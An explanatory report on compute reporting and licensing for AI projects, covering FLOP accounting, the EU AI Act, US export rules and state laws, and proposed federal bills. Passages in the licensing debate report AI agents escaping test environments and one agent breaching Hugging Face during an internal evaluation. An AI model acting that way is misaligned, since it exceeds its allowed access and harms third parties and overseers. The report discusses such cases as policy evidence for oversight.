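# Compliance reporting and corrective-action tracking for compute use in licensed and publicly funded AI projects

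## What is a compute report, and what is it for?

A compute report is a statement to a public authority or funder of the computing that an artificial intelligence (AI) project has used or plans to use. "Compute", short for computing power, can mean either the work that machines do in training or running a model or the hardware capacity available for that work. Governments ask for these reports for different reasons. A research agency that gave a university team time on a public supercomputer wants to know whether the team kept to its share. An export authority wants to know who ends up using the chips it allowed out of the country, and a safety regulator may want early notice that a company is training an unusually large model.

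Compliance reporting for AI compute is new and patchy. Export law and the European Union's AI Act include some of the necessary duties, and public computing programmes set their own terms. But no authority appears to run a complete system for collecting compute reports on AI projects, checking them, recording violations and tracking each correction to completion. The missing parts have been proposed or are already routine in other regulated fields.

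### Chips, operations and time

Developers train and run large AI models on accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, which are chips built for the repetitive arithmetic that neural networks need. A cluster is a set of accelerators that work as one system over a fast network, usually in a single data centre.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication, and is the unit for the total computation that goes into a model. FLOP/s is the number of these operations that a chip or cluster can perform each second. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, used both measures. It required companies to notify the government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and separately to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running continuously at 10²⁰ operations per second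 would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or a little under twelve days.

Data-centre operators count in chips and hours, so the other common unit is the chip-day, one accelerator running for one day. Converting chip-days into FLOP requires the chip's peak rate and its utilisation, the share of that peak which a real workload achieves. An H100 working with 16-bit numbers has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per day. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, it would perform about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per day. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then need about 2.9 million chip-days, or 20,000 chips running for almost five months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that training xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so a total reported without the number format is open to dispute.

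AI models use compute at several stages. In training, the model learns from a large body of data, and the first large run is the most compute-intensive part. Post-training follows, through fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) said in early 2024 that post-training typically took much less compute than the first run. A reporting form built on that assumption would miss a large reinforcement-learning run. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce outputs. Each answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but models produce a great many of them. Amazon's cloud business once estimated that inference made up 90% of its machine-learning workload.

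Most people also overlook the compute used before the final training run that produces a named model. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, point out that companies first spend compute on experiments at various scales, on generating synthetic data and on models they never release. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than to final training runs. Two accurate reports on the same model could therefore differ severalfold if one covers only the final run and the other covers the whole project. The instructions for a compute report have to state which of these the authority wants.

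### Why governments look at compute

The compute used to train frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Developers pay for it because larger training runs have reliably produced more capable systems. It is less clear how closely a particular model's total compute tracks the danger it poses, but that link is only part of the case for using compute as a point of oversight. Compute is also more practical to oversee because chips are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are information that people can easily copy. Sastry and colleagues list four properties that follow from this difference or accompany it.

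Large compute clusters are detectable. Amazon announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s that, by the study's calculation, would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, storage and networking. A load that size needs a grid connection and building permits, and the building is visible from the air. But most data centres also host work unrelated to AI, an operator could put one underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite images can't identify the model running on the machines. An authority needs the operator's own information for that, so detection makes reporting more useful but doesn't replace it.

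Compute is also excludable, meaning that the holder of a chip can keep others from using it. Anyone who wants to run a computation must own the hardware or rent it, and a cloud provider can cut off a tenant, most crudely by disconnecting the network. Algorithms are harder to control. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. Excludability makes a reporting duty enforceable, because an authority that controls access to the machines can make each month's access depend on the previous month's report.

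Compute can be counted. Cloud companies commonly bill by the chip-hour, so they must meter each customer's use regardless of regulation. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of technical monitoring methods, rates these billing records and related metadata as ready for use today, but each provider's records cover only its own services, and companies that own their machines are left out. Hardware capacity is easier to count than the work that went into one model, for which Sastry and colleagues found no fully standardised measure. Ansari also found that the approaches of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on figures from developers or providers, with no independent technical means of confirming them.

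The last property is concentration of supply. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. An authority that wants to know where the chips went therefore has few companies to ask. Market shares elsewhere in the supply chain are less settled. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at more than 90%, using sources from 2021 and 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* have since estimated that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the accelerators that Google designs, were equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before. That estimate illustrates how much an outsider can count from one supplier's sales. It also suggests that a registry built around Nvidia alone would now miss a large amount of computing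 capacity.

### Who can demand a report

A public authority can require figures from a project only if it has some power over it. At present, that power comes from three sources: money, chips and the law on models. The word "licensed" means something different for each.

When the state pays for compute, it can set requirements for a project as conditions of the award. The United States provides such compute through the National AI Research Resource, the United Kingdom through the AI Research Resource, and the European Union through its EuroHPC programme of shared supercomputers. A team in such a programme holds an allocation, which is permission to use a stated amount of machine time for a stated project, rather than a legal licence. Sastry and colleagues favour wider public access to compute but add that it needs oversight like any other AI development, since poorly supervised science funding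 has in the past paid for unjustifiably risky research. A funder that owns the supercomputer has the usage logs, but one that gives out credits for a commercial cloud has to get them from the provider.

Under export law, a licence permits the shipment or transfer of controlled chips, and the party that needs it may be a manufacturer, a reseller or a data centre rather than the developer who trains a model on them. The US export authority, the Bureau of Industry and Security, changed the scope of these controls in November 2026 with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes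 the new rule as apparently extending the bureau's authority to the service itself.

According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the trigger for the licence requirement is knowledge that a data centre will give a company from China, Macau or another country on the US arms-embargo list access to more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). TPP combines a chip's operations per second with the length of the numbers it handles, and aggregate TPP is the sum across chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation by the news site TechCrunch that 12 million TPP is the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s. Even chips already installed may need a licence if the data centre later takes on such a customer. According to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department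 Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule lets companies with US headquarters file monthly reports instead of obtaining the new licence for chips sent to five countries with a high risk of diversion.

The third hold is a duty on whoever develops a model, regardless of who paid for the chips or where they came from. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and requires the developer to assess and mitigate risks and report incidents. The developer does not need a permit to begin training. Licensing in the stricter sense, where a company may not start a large run without official approval, remains a proposal, and critics expect it to shut out competitors, centralise power or let the largest firms capture their regulator. Duties on developers also cover only part of the world's AI hardware.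 Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the hardware in operation at the end of 2025.

One project can fall under all three. A European start-up might train a large model on a EuroHPC machine that uses American chips. It would then have to report its machine time to the funder and its total FLOP to the European regulator, while the chips remained subject to a limit in TPP. Converting between these measures requires further information, because TPP measures capacity and does not include time. For example, a customer that rented 750 H100s for a year, at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, would complete roughly 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is just under the European threshold, and a few more weeks would push the total over it without changing the TPP.

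The report can also come from someone other than the developer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud companies, like banks in financial regulation, keep records, verify their customers' identities and check that what customers tell the authorities matches what they run. This would give a regulator a second account of the same activity, but it would also put a lot of sensitive information in one place. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator's collection of compute reports would be an unusually attractive target for commercial and foreign spies.

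### From authorisation to closure

Oversight of this kind runs in a cycle that starts when the authority approves an amount of compute and a purpose for it. The project then reports what it used. The authority or an auditor checks the report against other records and documents a finding if the project has not met a stated requirement. The project then removes the cause, with a named person responsible, a deadline and a test of success. The authority closes the finding once it has evidence that the correction worked.

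Where the law imposes a duty but requires no permit, as in the EU, the cycle starts with the report. EU law already refers to corrective action, but for monitoring products rather than compute. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines "post-market monitoring" as the provider's review of experience with AI systems in use, to identify any need for corrective or preventive action.

What an authority can learn from the cycle depends on the question it asks. Suppose a public programme grants a hospital research group 5,000 chip-days to train a model on clinical notes, and the group reports using 4,800. The operator's meter readings are almost enough on their own to show whether the group stayed within its allowance, provided that the group had no other machines.

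Whether the compute served the declared purpose is harder to establish. At the rate worked out above, 4,800 chip-days come to about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, and the bill would be the same if the group had trained on viral genomes instead. Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general figure, so this total would have had to be reported for a model trained on genomes but not for one trained on clinical notes. Sastry and colleagues note that a cluster serving customers needs constant internet traffic, while one in training usually reads data stored on site. Traffic patterns may therefore help to separate training from inference without inspecting the workload. They would reveal little about the kind of training data, which someone would have to check by examining the data, the code or the resulting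 model.

A compute report also doesn't show whether the model is safe. The hospital group could stay within its allowance, train on exactly the notes it declared, and still produce a system that reveals patients' records or gives dangerous advice. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to stop AI development altogether. The paper places compute monitoring in one category and model evaluations, inspections and resident auditors in another. It also treats training, post-training and inference as separate targets for restriction, since controls on training matter less once a dangerous model exists. After that, the risk comes from what people do with copies of the model, and a single copy can run on a small fraction of the hardware used to produce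 it.

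## Which laws require developers to report compute?

The EU's AI Act is the clearest current example of a law that requires developers to report their compute to a public authority. South Korea, California and New York also set compute thresholds, but use them to decide which developers must manage risks, publish safety plans or report incidents. Developers under those laws have to know whether their total exceeds the threshold, but generally don't have to disclose it. The United States came close to a federal reporting system in 2024, and members of Congress have since proposed several new ways to oversee the largest models.

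### The EU AI Act

The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Its duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Companies based outside the EU are also providers if they offer the model there. According to the European Commission, using a model internally can also count as putting it on the market if the model is essential to a product or service that the company supplies to others.

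The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The Act may still exclude a narrow model above the threshold or cover an unusually versatile one below it. The test comes from guidelines that are not legally binding, although the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

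Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation. Under Annex XI of the Act, this must include the computational resources used in training (for example, the number of floating-point operations), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Providers must keep the file up to date, but they only have to give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, on request, so for most models the compute figure may never leave the company. Providers of free, open-source models can be exempt from keeping the file, unless the model falls into the Act's higher category.

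The EU AI Act classes a model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if all of its training together used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission without waiting for a request, manage risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft.

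According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must give notice "without delay", and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The second trigger often makes the notice due before training ends. For example, the cluster from the previous section, with 20,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about two weeks. A company that had booked it for a five-month run would know long before then that the model would cross the threshold, so it could have to give notice before training started. That notice would rest on an estimate of training compute, which is subject to separate rules and a margin of error.

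The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. It is due once per model, and Article 52 sets no schedule for later compute reports. A provider that notified the Commission of a planned run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then trained for three times as long would have to update its documentation, but the Commission would see the new total only if it asked.

A provider can contest the classification by sending arguments with its notice. It has the burden of proving that its model, despite passing the threshold, is an exception whose specific characteristics keep it from presenting systemic risks. The provider might argue, for instance, that the model's capabilities fall well short of the most advanced ones. The Commission must reject arguments that lack enough support. Contesting doesn't suspend the duties, so a company that stopped its risk assessments while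 waiting for an answer would be taking a considerable risk. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

The Commission may also designate a model as having systemic risk without a notice, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Act's scientific panel. It can do this even if the model is below 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider must wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider a designation, and must give detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection, but Article 52 doesn't require the list to include their compute totals.

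Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. Most modifications fall far below the threshold and create no new duty. A company that exceeds it has to document only its own changes and any new training data.

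These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

The 10²⁵ threshold may soon become outdated. Ansari notes that the Act lets the Commission change the figure but includes no formula for updating it automatically, and cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold each year. At that rate, a tenfold increase in the threshold would offset around seventeen months of growth. A fixed threshold gradually covers more developers, including some whose models are no longer close to the frontier. Developers then submit more notices, and each notice is weaker evidence that a model is unusual.

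### The US proposal of 2024

The reporting duties in Executive Order 14110 rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand reports and records from industry for national defence. The Department of Commerce assigned its Bureau of Industry and Security to collect the reports. In January 2024 the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developers of models covered by the order, and in September it proposed making the reporting permanent.

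The draft rule (Federal Register, 2024) kept the executive order's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster. It narrowed the order's definition of a cluster by raising the connection speed that machines must exceed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The bureau planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which have a lower threshold of 10²³ operations.

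The draft also counted a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in neural-network arithmetic, as two operations. Its measure of a cluster's peak rate excluded "sparsity", a chip feature that skips some zeros in a calculation and so raises the advertised speed. The draft applied to a training run, whereas the EU's AI Act adds up the compute over a model's whole training. The draft's definition of training included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it didn't make clear whether a first run of 8 × 10²⁵ operations and a later one of 4 × 10²⁵ would count together.

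Notices would have been due by email on the 15th of January, April, July and October. Each would have covered the next six months, so a company filing in April would have had to include anything planned up to 15 October. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, or seven days if the questions only clarified an earlier answer. If a filing was incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to send a corrected version, and the bureau could have repeated this until nothing was missing. A company with no more activities to report would have had to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing. The 14-day correction process is a simple form of corrective-action tracking, although it would have applied only to the paperwork and not to the company's conduct.

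Most of the questions weren't about compute. The bureau had to ask how the company protected its training runs, who owned and held the model weights (the trained parameters), and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which people try to make a system fail or misbehave. The 10²⁶ figure therefore mainly determined who received the questionnaire. The executive order addressed compute more directly for clusters, requiring reports of each one's location and total computing power.

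Two objections to a system like this are the work it creates and the danger of gathering so much sensitive information in one place. On the first, the bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all well resourced, exceeded the thresholds, and that the survey would take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents. With 15 respondents, that is about 333 hours each, or eight weeks' work for one person. Even if the bureau's estimate were several times too low, the cost would be trivial for a company that can afford 10²⁶ operations. The number of respondents was likely to grow. The bureau said that all or virtually all models in use fell below the threshold, but Epoch AI later estimated Grok 4's compute at five times the threshold. The bureau expected such growth and noted that the Secretary of Commerce could raise the thresholds.

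The objection about security is harder to answer. The bureau's files would have held the locations of the largest clusters, the measures that protected them and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. In the draft, the bureau called this information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish such material unless the president decides that withholding it is contrary to national defence. But that rule would not stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking in, which is the threat Sastry and colleagues had in mind.

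In *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Alan Estevez, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said the reports would help the government understand the capabilities and security of the most advanced systems. The bureau had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, and none appears to have followed. The Defense Production Act is still in force, so a later administration could propose reporting requirements again without waiting for Congress.

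### South Korea and the American states

South Korea, California and New York set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. The table compares their laws with the EU's.

| Law | Threshold | Who reports | What, and how often | To whom | Compute figure required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP for a notice; about 10²³ for documentation | Provider of the model | One notice per model, within two weeks; documentation on request | European Commission and its AI Office | Yes |
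| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree | 10²⁶ FLOP | AI business operator | Results of its risk management | Ministry of Science and ICT | No, coverage only |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developer | Public safety framework and model reports; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; incidents as they occur | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | No, coverage only |
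| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ operations | Large frontier developer | Public safety framework; incidents within 72 hours | The public and a new state office | No, coverage only |

Illinois legislators have passed a similar bill, SB 315. It was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared it with the California and New York laws and a federal draft.

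California's count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the first training run, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by moving compute into post-training. Each developer calculates its own total and decides whether the law applies, but it doesn't report the total to anyone outside the company, and it notifies no one if it decides the law doesn't apply. A state official who suspected a mistake would have no filed figure to compare with a cloud provider's records. Under the EU's rules, a figure is on file for some models, and failing to submit a required notice is itself a breach.

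These state laws place no duties on cloud providers that would fill the gap. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose obligations only on model developers, while SB 1047, an earlier California bill that failed, would also have placed them on compute providers and auditors.

A law that applies only above a compute threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* reports that some observers worry about this "regulatory cliff" in SB 53. The incentive is probably weak for the largest companies, since a model trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations would struggle to compete with theirs. It matters more for a smaller developer that could finish a training run at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and avoid the law altogether.

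### Does anyone license training?

No jurisdiction appears to require a licence to train AI models. An EU provider notifies the Commission but does not need its permission to train, and the Commission's decision under Article 52 concerns the model's classification. China requires some providers of public generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, but these are conditions for offering the service. The United States has used export controls to restrict existing models. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic said that such controls halted access to two of its models on 12 June 2026, and that access resumed on 1 July after the government lifted the restrictions.

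The best-known American licensing proposal is a 2023 framework from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, under which an independent body would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models. Their later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, relies on testing instead. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, it would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up an evaluation programme, and set fines of at least $1 million a day for non-compliance. Developers would have to submit their models for government testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. They could begin training without approval. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment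 on Capitol Hill* that the senators were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill.

Two proposals from that autumn go further. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would ban superintelligence and, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules and a process for reviewing models. After the pause, that review could work much like a training licence. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework released on 1 October, would license the company instead. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a system modelled on the oversight of national banks. Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, a new authority would approve smaller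 ones, and each charter would need renewal after ten years. Executives would certify safety and compliance quarterly under penalty of perjury, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. The framework doesn't yet define an "AI company", and Jayapal hasn't introduced it as a bill.

Other proposals let developers train and release models by default and give the government a way to intervene. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It covers only developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, says that its basic duties, transparency and incident reporting, would apply from the day a developer crosses the threshold, whatever the developer's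 revenue. Developers would register with a new official in the Department of Commerce, who could raise the compute threshold by rule, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The bill would license the independent organisations that check developers' safety frameworks, not the developers themselves. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend development of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

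The outline of the SAFE AI Act, which three House members from both parties released on 19 November, follows a similar pattern. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, lists compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers, but does not mention a training licence. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* describes a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated. Under that draft, the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model and show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

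The AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, sets its compute threshold in dollars instead of FLOP. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the threshold is $100 million of training compute at US cloud prices, along with a test of the operator's revenue. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, that buys 40 million H100-hours, or roughly 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Invoices are easier to audit than operations, but the equivalent threshold in FLOP would rise automatically whenever cloud prices fell.

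### The case for and against a licence

Supporters of stricter controls distrust self-regulation. When she released the SAFE AI outline, Representative Sara Jacobs argued that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory audits, told AP (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026) that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful. Both arguments would also support audits, so neither establishes a need for training licences in particular.

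In July 2026, an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The breach began during an internal evaluation with a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so a rule that requires testing before release would come too late for an accident of that kind. The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't cover it either, because the bill applies only to systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. Before a model exists, a training licence could set conditions on the developer's own experiments, such as isolated networks or limits on what an agent can access. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power also extends to internal use, but an official could use it only after learning of an imminent danger.

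The main difficulty with a licence is that the developer applies for it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The regulator would see only the planned compute, a description of the data and the developer's safety plan, so it would either approve nearly everything or refuse on thin evidence. More detailed conditions in the law would also go out of date sooner. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for avoiding this by licensing expert verifiers instead of writing technical standards into the statute. That approach would depend on the verifiers being competent and independent of the companies they assess.

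Industry groups worry more about restriction in general. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, has warned that an overly restrictive approach "not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge". A licence based on compute alone would be open to that complaint, because it would treat a harmless model and a dangerous one alike if they took the same number of operations. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, arguing that it could hold back American technology.

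Hawley has since proposed another remedy with Senator Chris Murphy. Their bill, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, would make developers liable if they knew or should have known that an AI agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Liability requires no compute threshold and no agency to process applications. But it deters developers through the fear of paying damages afterwards, and offers little protection against harm too large for any company to pay for.

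Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, but AP found in December that lawmakers had not agreed on the core of a bill, and Trump could veto one. If a law passes, the FRONTIER Act's combination of registration, audits and emergency powers looks more likely to be the model than a training licence, since the Act has sponsors in both parties. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan may go ahead with a revised version without Obernolte, who has not signed on to her changes. Through registration, the Department of Commerce would learn which developers had passed 10²⁶ operations. The rules under the Act could settle whether developers would also have to state by how much.

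## How is training compute calculated, and how large is the error?

Developers usually calculate the number of operations in a training run from the chips they used or from the size of the model and its data, rather than counting the operations directly. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out both methods, and a developer may use either, or one of its own, if the result is accurate enough. In an invented example, a company trains a language model with 200 billion parameters on 4,096 H100s over 60 days.

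### Calculating from the hardware

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak rate in FLOP/s and U the average utilisation. For the invented project, 4,096 chips × 5.184 million seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.4 gives 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

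The number of chips and the time come from ordinary records, and the peak rate comes from the manufacturer's data sheet, which lists several rates. Nvidia also advertises a rate about twice as high that relies on sparsity, the feature that the US draft rule left out of its count. With that rate and the same 40%, the company would report 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the same work. The H100 is also about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The European Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of number length, so a switch to 8-bit training could double the FLOP a cluster produces in a day. The chips' TPP would stay the same, because that score already accounts for number length.

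Utilisation is the least certain of the four. In its worked examples, the European Commission assumes 50% for two models whose developers had published only their chip-hours. At 50%, the invented project's total would be 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total crosses that threshold at about 48%, so a developer that assumed its utilisation instead of measuring it could pick a plausible number on either side.

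### Calculating from the model

The architecture method ignores the chips and counts the operations that the model's design requires. For a dense transformer, the standard type of language model in which every parameter works on every token, the approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed in training. A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. If the company trained its 200-billion-parameter model on 7 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × 2 × 10¹¹ × 7 × 10¹², or 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as before.

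The guidelines give the 6 without deriving it and cite *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. In the forward pass, the model processes a token by multiplying by each parameter and adding the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. The backward pass calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the model's error. It takes about four more operations per parameter, two to carry the error back through the layers and two to find the adjustment, for a total of about six.

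The hardware method can also overstate the total by including repeated calculations. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. If they repeat the whole forward pass, the chips perform eight operations per parameter instead of six. The European Commission excludes this recomputation. If the company took its utilisation from counters on the chips, which include the extra work, it could report 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 8.4 × 10²⁴.

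The formula also underestimates compute if D counts only distinct tokens. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on 61 billion tokens, going through them 164 times. The model therefore processed about 10 trillion tokens, and training took 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to meet the indicative test for a general-purpose model. A developer that ignored the repeats would calculate roughly 10²¹ FLOP.

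Sparse models need a different value for P, usually the number of parameters used for each token. In a "mixture of experts", the most common sparse design, the model sends each token through only a few of its parts. If the invented model had 200 billion parameters but used 20 billion for each token, training would take about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and using the total for P would overstate that tenfold. The European Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but offers the formula only for "some dense large language models".

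The formula 6 × P × D can underestimate compute for long passages of text because it leaves out the operations a transformer uses to compare each token with the others in its context, the text it considers at once. Under a footnote in the guidelines, the formula is acceptable if the model has many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. Almost every model meets that condition, since a twelfth of even a million-token context is only about 83,000. Kaplan and colleagues instead compared that twelfth with the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. By their calculation, a model with a width of 16,384, trained entirely on passages of 128,000 tokens, would need about two thirds more operations than the formula gives. The invented project would then come to about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers commonly use passages that long only in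 a short, late phase of training, so the usual error is smaller.

The two methods may agree only because they rely on the same calculation. Engineers often calculate utilisation by applying the factor of 6 to the tokens processed per second and dividing by the chips' peak rate. If the company's 40% came from that calculation, putting it into the hardware formula returns the architecture estimate. The comparison is informative only if utilisation was measured separately.

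### What does a 30% margin allow?

The European Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. For the invented project, the true total could be anywhere from 5.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.09 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company could therefore report a figure that is within the margin and below the threshold, even if the model's true total exceeds the threshold.

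For a run that actually used 10²⁵ FLOP, the margin allows any estimate from 7.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so two careful teams could honestly report figures that differ by almost a factor of two.

Providers don't have to add the margin before comparing their total with the threshold. Under the guidelines, they estimate their cumulative compute before the first large run and notify the Commission if the estimate reaches the threshold. With an estimate of 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the company doesn't have to notify the Commission, but it should keep monitoring its actual and expected compute. If better measurements later put the total above 10²⁵ FLOP, it would have to do so.

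The Commission allows a 30% margin because precise figures are hard to obtain, for example before training ends. That justifies the margin for a planned run, but it looks generous for a finished one, when the developer already has the chip-hours and token count. The guidelines don't set a tighter margin for finished models, but they do expect providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

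### What has to be counted?

Which compute counts depends on the purpose of the calculation. For models without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. To test a model against the 10²⁵ threshold, a provider needs a cumulative total, which generally covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

Post-training belongs in the cumulative total because it updates the parameters. Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to calculate because the model first writes many attempts and then learns from some of them. Writing an attempt requires only the forward pass, which takes two operations per parameter for each token. If the developer trains on one attempt in ten, writing them all takes 20 operations per parameter for every token it keeps, compared with six for the training itself. The Commission's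 annex doesn't mention these attempts explicitly, but its general rule and its treatment of synthetic data suggest that they count. Training a separate "reward model" to score the attempts does not count.

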